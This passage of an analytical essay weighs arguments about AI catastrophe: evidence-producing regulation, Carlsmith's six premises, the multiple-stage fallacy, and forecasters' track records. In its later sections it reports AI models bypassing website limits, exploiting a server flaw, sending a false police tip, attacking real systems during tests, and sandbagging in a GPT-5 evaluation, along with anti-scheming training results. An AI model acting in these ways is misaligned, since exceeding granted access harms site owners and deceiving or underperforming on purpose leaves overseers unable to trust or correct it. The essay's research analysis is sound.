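Even accurate evidence can mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successful flights are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 1 in 10 chance of exploding on each flight would complete nine in a row about 39% of the time.

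Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run such a campaign, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also noticed that five of Bommasani's co-authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that their 2024 article didn't disclose them. Readers deserved to know about those ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong.

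The comparison with tobacco is limited, because cigarettes had already killed a great many people when the industry asked for more research, while the evidence for an AI catastrophe really is incomplete. "We need more evidence" also does badly on Buterin's test, since anyone can use it to put off any rule. But campaigners could likewise defend any rule by claiming that the evidence is missing because companies are hiding it. Both sides would be easier to trust if they said in advance what evidence would change their minds.

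By mid-2025 the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and a larger group acknowledged that industries had misused calls for evidence to justify inaction, and this time they listed their ties to companies. They wanted researchers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also said that governments shouldn't wait for complete evidence before acting, because policy could help produce it.

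### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels tell people what they are eating.

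They list fifteen goals for AI rules of this kind. Developers would register their most capable systems with the government, let independent experts assess the risks, describe their security measures and report serious incidents promptly. The law would protect employees who reveal violations. Courts could compare one company's safety documents with its competitors', so a firm that had barely looked for dangers would stand out. In February 2025, by their count, the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen goals, while the United Kingdom and the United States each met one.

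People on both sides of the argument about catastrophe support many of these rules. Narayanan and Kapoor call for "evidence-seeking policies" and favour incident reporting and whistleblower protection however AI develops. The AI Futures Project also supports both measures, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies. In November 2025, members of the two teams published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

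The rules fit the principle of public justification well. A company that must report accidents loses little freedom, and a person can support the requirement without believing that AI might kill everyone. Some companies fear that the reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information.

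An incident law has to specify who must report, what counts as an incident, and who receives the report. A safety test is poor evidence if a company pays for it, rushes it before a launch and can keep a bad result private, so the public also needs to know the conditions of the test. Some information, such as how to get around a model's safeguards, may be too dangerous to publish. Outsiders then have to rely on a regulator or an independent laboratory to check it for them.

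Broad agreement hasn't guaranteed action either. In the later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that they have yet to see concrete US federal action, even on shared proposals such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. They blame a system in which too many people can block a decision. If they are right, more research on AI risk won't be enough to get these proposals adopted.

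Reporting rules also don't determine what a government should do with the reports. Bommasani's group suggests agreeing in advance on which findings would trigger which response, as governments do in disaster planning. For example, if independent testers found that a model could escape its developer's control, a law might require the company to stop training more capable ones until it could show that it had fixed the problem. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary could accept this law because they expect the condition never to apply. But it would give much less reassurance to people who think a system could pass every test and then cause a catastrophe, so they would have much less reason to accept it and would want restrictions before any test had failed.

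## How much uncertainty each step adds, and which steps can now be tested

A chain of likely steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. If an argument has ten steps and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. At 80% a step, it is about 11%. People who distrust long arguments about AI often cite this arithmetic, which is correct but easy to misuse. By late 2026, people could also replace some of the guesses in these arguments with observations of what AI systems had done in tests and on real websites.

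### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the argument that AI may take control away from humanity into six premises and gives each a probability. The argument is about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly accurately what gaining power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, hacking or persuasion.

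| Premise, by 2070 (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
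| The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least confident about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expected developers to have trouble controlling the goals of systems they select for good measured behaviour. But he thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that only some systems would have a reason to fake good behaviour. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the loss of everything, and that such a disaster might make governments act.

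He didn't put much trust in the final probability. When he used low and high figures for every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also felt that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and he knew that most of the people he talked to about the subject were already worried about it.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes at each step could account for this. If the first five figures rise to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the product doubles to about 10%. Estimates that are slightly too low at every step can therefore make the final estimate too low by a factor of two.

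### When multiplying misleads

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't estimate an outcome's probability by listing the stages that lead to it and multiplying their probabilities. The online entry *multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection. People are reluctant to say 95% or 99%, so they give each stage a middling probability, and almost any event looks unlikely once it is split into enough stages. A person who already doubts the conclusion will also be tempted to add more stages.

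The entry's example is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination for president and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, which implied at most about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. At 50% each, the remaining two would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

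The main mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when passing each one was evidence that Trump would pass the next. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 10% chance that his appeal would last, and that he had a 90% chance of passing each stage if it did and a 45% chance if it didn't. His chance of passing the first stage is then about 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is 6%, about four times Silver's figure, and once he has passed four, his chance of passing the last two is 59%.

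Silver also counted a sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later wrote, "we basically got the Republican race wrong". Trump's win alone can't show that 2% was too low in August, since unlikely things happen, and according to the entry, a low figure may have been reasonable then.

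People can underestimate the chance of an outcome by considering only one route to it. If AI could cause a catastrophe in three unrelated ways, each with a 20% chance, the chance of escaping all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the chance of catastrophe is 49%. That chance is lower if the three tend to happen together, and only 20% if they always do. Carlsmith treats his 5% as a lower bound because an AI system might seek power without meeting all his premises, and because he leaves out deliberate misuse of AI.

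Carlsmith knew about Yudkowsky's objection and tried to guard against it. He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives about 5%, as the original six did. The three-premise version is a weak check because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

Yudkowsky's advice never to multiply goes too far. Some outcomes need several things to happen, and someone who guesses the final probability directly can easily overlook some of them. According to *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), people allegedly tend not to multiply even when the steps are independent. Yudkowsky's point that one success makes the next more likely may explain the habit, since this is usually true in everyday life.

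AI could cause a catastrophe by any of several routes, while a particular plan for preventing one is usually a chain that works only if every step does. A founder who dismisses the danger as a long chain of guesses should also multiply the probabilities of the steps in their own plan.

### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful chain leaves out the possibility that the whole argument is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include it with a standard formula, in which X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that":

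P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of catastrophe and has a 30% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, the risk is 2%. The total risk is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7, or about 16%, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is sound. So a critic who is 70% sure that the argument fails still has good reason to worry.

Ord and his co-authors mainly considered reports that a disaster is almost impossible, such as studies of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

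An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals, though most were slips in rounding or copying. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft near Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

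The same correction applies to assurances from AI companies. Suppose a company calculates that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then about 6 in 10,000. Refining the original figure would hardly change that total, so the company would do more good by having someone look for flaws in the reasoning.

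For arguments about the future of AI, the correction can change a moderate probability a great deal, as it did when 50% became 16%. Ord and colleagues say that it makes little difference to moderate probabilities, but they had in mind arguments with a small chance of error, and arguments about the future of AI are much less secure than calculations in physics. The correction also lowers probabilities close to 100%. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of doom, but they allow a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and a 30% chance of doom in that case, their overall estimate should be about 85%.

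The risk if the argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. In the first example, raising it from 2% to 10% would bring the total to 22%. A second argument helps only if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Two arguments that both assume AI systems will pursue long-term goals, for example, would both fail if that assumption were false.

### When people are unsure of every premise

Carlsmith gave one figure for each premise, although he was unsure of all of them. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in a Future Fund essay contest, argues that this uncertainty changes the typical answer. Bates asked 42 people, a third of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, to estimate a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed advanced AI would be invented. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, close to the average of 23.2% they gave when he asked about catastrophe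 directly. Yet Bates's headline figure is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

A smaller example explains the gap. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and experts are evenly split between 10% and 90% on each. Each step averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5%. Bates instead builds many artificial forecasts by combining different answers for the different steps. In this example, half of the combinations come out below 1% because they include at least two low figures, while one in eight comes out at 73%. The average of all the combinations is still 12.5%, even though most are well below it.

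So Bates is right that the typical combination is low. His critics objected to how he reduced the whole range to one number. He used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the few very high results than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of his results is 9.65%.

The critics are right about deciding whether to take a gamble. If a coin toss decides whether a bag contains 1 winning ticket in 100 or 49 in 100, the chance of drawing a winner is 25%, but the kind of average Bates uses gives about 9%. Someone who relied on that figure would refuse a bet that pays $80 for a winning ticket and loses $20 otherwise, even though the bet gains $5 on average.

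Bates replied that his average has advantages when combining different forecasters' opinions, and that the choice of average wasn't his main point. He thinks a single number hides what matters. By his calculation, there is about a one in three chance that the risk is below 1%, and an 8% chance that it is above 35%. He wants funders to spend more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world, for example by studying whether alignment will be easy. This advice is good whichever average is correct. He also doesn't think 1.6% is negligible, since he would hesitate to donate bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had that chance of killing him.

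The calculation also depends on whether the doubts about different steps are connected. In the three-step example, suppose that one unknown fact, such as how hard alignment is, makes every step 90% likely or every step 10% likely, with equal chance. The average probability that all three steps hold then rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. For the same reason, Trump's nomination was more likely than winning six coin tosses in a row.

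### Capability and incentives

By December 2026, the first of Carlsmith's premises had largely come true, at least for hacking, one of the abilities he lists. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network without deliberately adding a way in. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it asked those two OpenAI models and an older one to take over the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older model never succeeded.

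The result surprised the people who built the test, who had spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models also planned in the sense Carlsmith meant, working for hours without human help, testing their own hypotheses and building tools as they needed them.

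The evidence for strategic awareness is narrower. OpenAI found that models in training reasoned at length about whether they were being tested and what the test would reward. A model could correctly recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction. Such reasoning is part of the strategic awareness Carlsmith described, but he was concerned with an understanding of power over people.

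The second premise now needs little argument, since several companies are competing to build such systems. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the Chinese company Z.AI delayed its model GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests, then released it for anyone to download. It also reports that the low cost of such models has made them popular around the world.

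If someone accepts the first two premises and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures from 2021, the product is about 10%, twice his original estimate. This is only a starting point, because what they have learned since 2021 should also change those four figures.

### Whether safe systems are harder to build

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Developers have built useful systems that sometimes disobey. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to. Anthropic has published case studies in which a model acted against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation.

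But Carlsmith's premise is that safe systems are *much harder* to build, and some attempts to fix the problem have worked well. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent safety lab, trained two models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other, though serious failures still occurred occasionally.

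It is hard to know how much of that improvement is real, because the models had also become better at recognising tests, and some may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Apollo Research had already seen a model adjust its behaviour to a test. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes performed badly on purpose to avoid losing abilities it needed for a longer-term goal. The goals the testers put in its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was, so the result is better evidence that a model can do this than that it would without such a goal.

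### From small incidents to large ones

The fourth premise requires AI systems to seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. Real incidents have occurred, but on a far smaller scale. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, the company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

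Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the models were mostly being persistent. When they couldn't finish a task as instructed, they worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. One exploited a flaw in a university's server to complete a calculation, and another accessed public data without paying the usual fee. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, apparently because it was making up sample text for the form.

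More serious incidents, in which Claude models attacked the systems of real organisations during tests of hacking ability, had come to light earlier in the year. According to Anthropic, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

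These cases support part of the fourth premise by showing that AI systems can cross boundaries people expected them to respect, and that people make mistakes in setting those boundaries. They are weak evidence of power-seeking, since a model that breaks a rule to finish an assigned calculation isn't gathering resources to resist control. A critic could reasonably reply that power-seeking would begin with this kind of persistence, because money, access and freedom from interruption help with almost any task. So far, though, nobody has seen this behavior escalate to damage anywhere near Carlsmith's threshold.

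### Permanent loss of control

No observation has directly tested the fifth premise, and without it the argument supports only a very bad accident, not a permanent loss of power. AISI's network had automated protection but no human defenders, and it was much smaller and simpler than most real networks. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

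Some of these limits may make the models look less capable than they are. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve the models' performance. But even a model that could break into any company would still have to keep what it took while governments, companies and other AI systems tried to stop it.

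How well people respond is therefore half of the question, and the incidents of 2026 offer some early evidence. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to prompt corrections, and they did. Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet, and the White House began requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a search of recent tests and reported no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own containment software. But Claude sent the false tip on 18 July and Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September. The ten-week delay did no harm because the police had already marked the message as spam, but a similar delay would matter much more with a system that was copying itself or hiding evidence of its actions.

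The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence about the fifth premise, because it would be likely at this stage whether or not the premise is true. Suppose someone starts at Carlsmith's 40% and thinks a run of small, corrected incidents is 90% likely if people would always regain control, and 80% likely if people would eventually lose it. Seeing such a run should lower their estimate only to about 37%.

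Researchers can still test parts of the step. AISI plans to isolate its network better and to start models both inside and outside it, and testers could add human defenders and measure how quickly they notice and remove an intruder. It would be reassuring if the model failed such tests, since a model that can't get past a competent security team is unlikely to overpower a whole society. Success would be harder to interpret, because no experiment can reproduce how the whole world would respond or show that a loss of control would be permanent.

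The last premise, that such a loss would be a catastrophe, depends mostly on values. Carlsmith gave it 95%, allowing for the possibility that AI systems would create a good future of their own. No test of a model's abilities could settle whether people should accept that future if they hadn't chosen it.

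## How well unusual forecasts about AI have done

No test can yet show whether people would permanently lose control of AI, so many people decide whom to believe based on who has been right about AI so far. People who worried early relied mostly on abstract arguments, and those who dismissed them mostly cited precedent.

The journalist Dylan Matthews was one of the sceptics. He thought of effective altruism as mainly concerned with malaria nets and farm animals, but at a conference in 2015 he found that most people there wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist might be distracting the movement from the enormous good it could do for poor people and animals. Matthews (2026) took this back in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calling it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

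He blames two habits of thought. He had assumed, much as Karnofsky had in 2007, that if AI were so important, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Matthews now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he supposed, or have less reason to try. He also distrusted anything that took several leaps of imagination. He took self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but in 2015 the case for more general AI still depended on abstract reasoning and extrapolation.

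His concession is narrower than his title suggests. He regrets dismissing the idea that AI might improve quickly and matter enormously. He doesn't say he should have adopted the early worriers' views on how dangerous AI was, since they disagreed about that among themselves. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, and still considers this kind of speculation unreliable, although it worked "shockingly well in this case".

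Matthews now works for the successor to Open Philanthropy, which has long funded AI safety, so he has some interest in the conclusion. A bigger weakness is that much of his evidence comes from people who did well. At the conference he met Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shapes Claude's personality, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. Their careers suggest that they were right to expect a lot from AI, but don't show how many people with equally strange expectations of other technologies were wrong. A fairer test would collect forecasts from both camps in advance and score them all.

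### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a test of this kind from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mainly about world politics. They answered 172 questions, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

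The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's forecasts. Perhaps neither group felt much pressure to change them, because events won't settle the question for a long time.

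The estimates also varied widely between forecasters and with the wording of the question. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero chance of extinction by AI, the highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest. Members of the public gave a median 5% chance of extinction from any cause when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when asked for odds and given examples of very rare events. The tournament is therefore better evidence of which group worried more than of how large the risk is.

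By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
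| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, though even the experts thought each one less likely than not. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single success than to four. If they had been independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

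The specialists expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which happened to be right for AI. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

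The institute also found almost no correlation between how well participants did on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long-term risks. The scores are therefore of very little use for deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to adopt.

### The expert panel and the mathematics of 2026

The institute now regularly questions a panel of more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

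Panellists who gave low figures pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. They also noted that Olympiad contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. At a rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of another within five years would be about 18% even without AI, which is close to the typical forecast for 2030.

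Precedent was a poor guide to AI's progress in mathematics. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who had set out to challenge inflated claims about AI, conceded a bet in 2026 over whether it could write a paper worthy of a leading journal. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the six, that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

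According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), had never expected to see even a weaker version proved in his lifetime. Both mathematicians, despite their expertise, underestimated how soon a proof would come.

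The panel's forecasts may still score well because of the rules for resolving the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave only a 2% chance by 2027 but 40% by 2030. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. The proofs of 2026 therefore can't qualify before late 2028, and the International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether to award its prize for the Riemann proof. A panellist who gave a low figure for 2027 may have read the rules carefully or may have badly underestimated AI, and we won't be able to tell which from the score.

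The panel has also been too cautious about software. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes.

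Although the panel has raised its expectations of AI, it still expects much less than many people in AI safety do. If AI comes to outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work this century, the median expert expected this to happen around 2050. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from June and July 2026, found that the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one in ten chance of at least 10%. The panel has underestimated AI before and may be doing so again, but economic growth depends on much more than what AI can do.

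People who are worried about AI have forecast some things well and others badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job better than people would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the best model's score on a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

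Members of the group who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. The survey suggests that worried people understand technical progress better than they understand the public's reaction to it, which matters to anyone planning a campaign.

### Forecasts that failed

People who reasoned abstractly about the future have also been badly wrong. In the 1990s, an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts called the Extropians included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Hal Finney and Wei Dai. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) was surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk the group had covered by 1996. He also reviewed predictions that seven Extropians made in 1995, including when people would be able to live indefinitely and when self-replicating machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither has happened,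 and Matthews cites the review as a case of speculation going badly wrong. Anyone who credits this style of reasoning with foreseeing the importance of AI should also count these predictions against it.

Yudkowsky's early forecast of how AI would develop has also fitted events poorly so far. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that once an AI could improve itself, it might go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected slower progress spread across many organisations. Since then, several companies have improved their models step by step, at enormous expense and largely in public view. A rule that extended the current trend did well in the tournament, and it wouldn't have done so well if AI had jumped ahead suddenly.

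Yudkowsky maintains that he did better than Hanson in their debate, and he may still be right about the later stages. In mathematics, AI went from its first fairly famous result to the Riemann hypothesis in exactly six months. But anyone who planned in 2008 for a sudden leap by one small project would have prepared for the wrong decade and probably the wrong kind of organisation.

Other forecasters expected too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among the five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The only success was the Olympiad gold medal. Five predictions are too few to establish a success rate, and the site deliberately picks the loudest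 ones, which tend to be extreme.

Broader reviews of futurists disagree. *Futurism's Track Record* gives its writer's impression, from reading many old predictions, that futurists judged what technology would make possible far better than educated opinion did, but were often too optimistic about dates and had little ability to foresee the long-term social effects. Karnofsky took a fairly favourable view of futurists on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu chose futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones so that he couldn't favour those who had turned out right. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* sums up Luu's verdict on their record as "quite bad" and says he counts it as evidence against current efforts to plan for the distant future.

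### Luck, vagueness and dates

Luu's precaution matters because a few bold predictions come true by luck, and people remember those. Suppose 1,000 people each make one bold prediction. Ten have real insight and are right half the time, while the other 990 are right 2% of the time. About 25 predictions will come true, only five of them from people with insight. Someone who has been right once therefore has about a 12% chance of being right the next time. That is nearly five times the group's average, so one success is real evidence of insight, but it is still far below the 50% rate of the people who have it.

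A longer record is more convincing. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whom Matthews singles out, finished third and fourteenth of the 421 people in the survey Epoch AI describes. Both were already known for their work on AI, so luck is less likely to explain their results than those of an unknown person who finished near the top.

Vague predictions are much harder to score. Matthews praises the people who worried early about AI for being open to the idea that it could be hugely important, but almost nothing that happened between 2015 and 2026 could have shown that this openness was mistaken. The prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 could have failed, so its success is stronger evidence of good forecasting.

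A forecaster can also be right about a technology's direction but wrong about the timing. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it with AI about twenty months after his statement. Mayland was wise to give the statement a lot of weight in his forecast, even though it was wrong about the date and the company.

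A small error like that hardly matters in a forecast about mathematics, but a larger one can ruin a plan. A donor who in 2015 expected dangerous AI by 2020, and spent everything before then, would have been right about the direction but would have had no money left once researchers had capable models to study, which is when most of the opportunity came.

### From forecasting AI to deciding what to do

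The record of people who worried about AI early is a good reason to take them seriously when they predict what AI will be able to do next. It supports the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that people can build advanced AI systems, much more than the later ones about whether those systems would seek power and keep it.

Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky called the mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. Claude did nothing like this, but Bostrom was illustrating a danger, not predicting what every successful system would do, so the proof doesn't refute him. It is still some evidence against the idea that a machine able to solve such a problem would already be beyond human control.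 As Understanding AI points out, the ability needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

Smaller disasters may provide a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute found in mid-2026 that the median expert gave a 62% chance of AI causing an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Assuming such an event happens, the experts gave a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in a system such as a power grid. Such an event would confirm that AI can do serious harm, but a power grid error would provide little evidence about whether AI systems might seize control.

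Choosing a strategy requires another kind of forecast. Someone deciding whether to found an AI company needs to judge how the company would change the world, and a good record of predicting test scores doesn't show that they can. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a similar gap in AI systems built for forecasting. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about how likely one thing is if another happens.

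Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who uses it to choose a policy. Suppose governments tend to restrict AI only after seeing signs of danger. A forecaster could then correctly predict more accidents in countries with restrictions than in those without. A minister who took this to mean that restrictions cause accidents might repeal a law that was preventing them.

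## Whether anyone can tell if an indirect plan will help or harm

The minister who might repeal a useful law has overlooked a single fact that would remove the whole reason for the repeal. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, uses the term "crucial consideration" for a fact or argument like this, which would overturn a person's conclusions about where to direct their efforts. He imagines a hiker who carefully works out a bearing and how much water to carry, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. Reading the needle more carefully wouldn't help, because it could be pointing in any direction.

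The case for an indirect AI plan is especially vulnerable to later discoveries, because a planner who misjudges how one company or government will react may be wrong about whether the plan helps or harms, as well as by how much.

### How useful safety research could raise the risk

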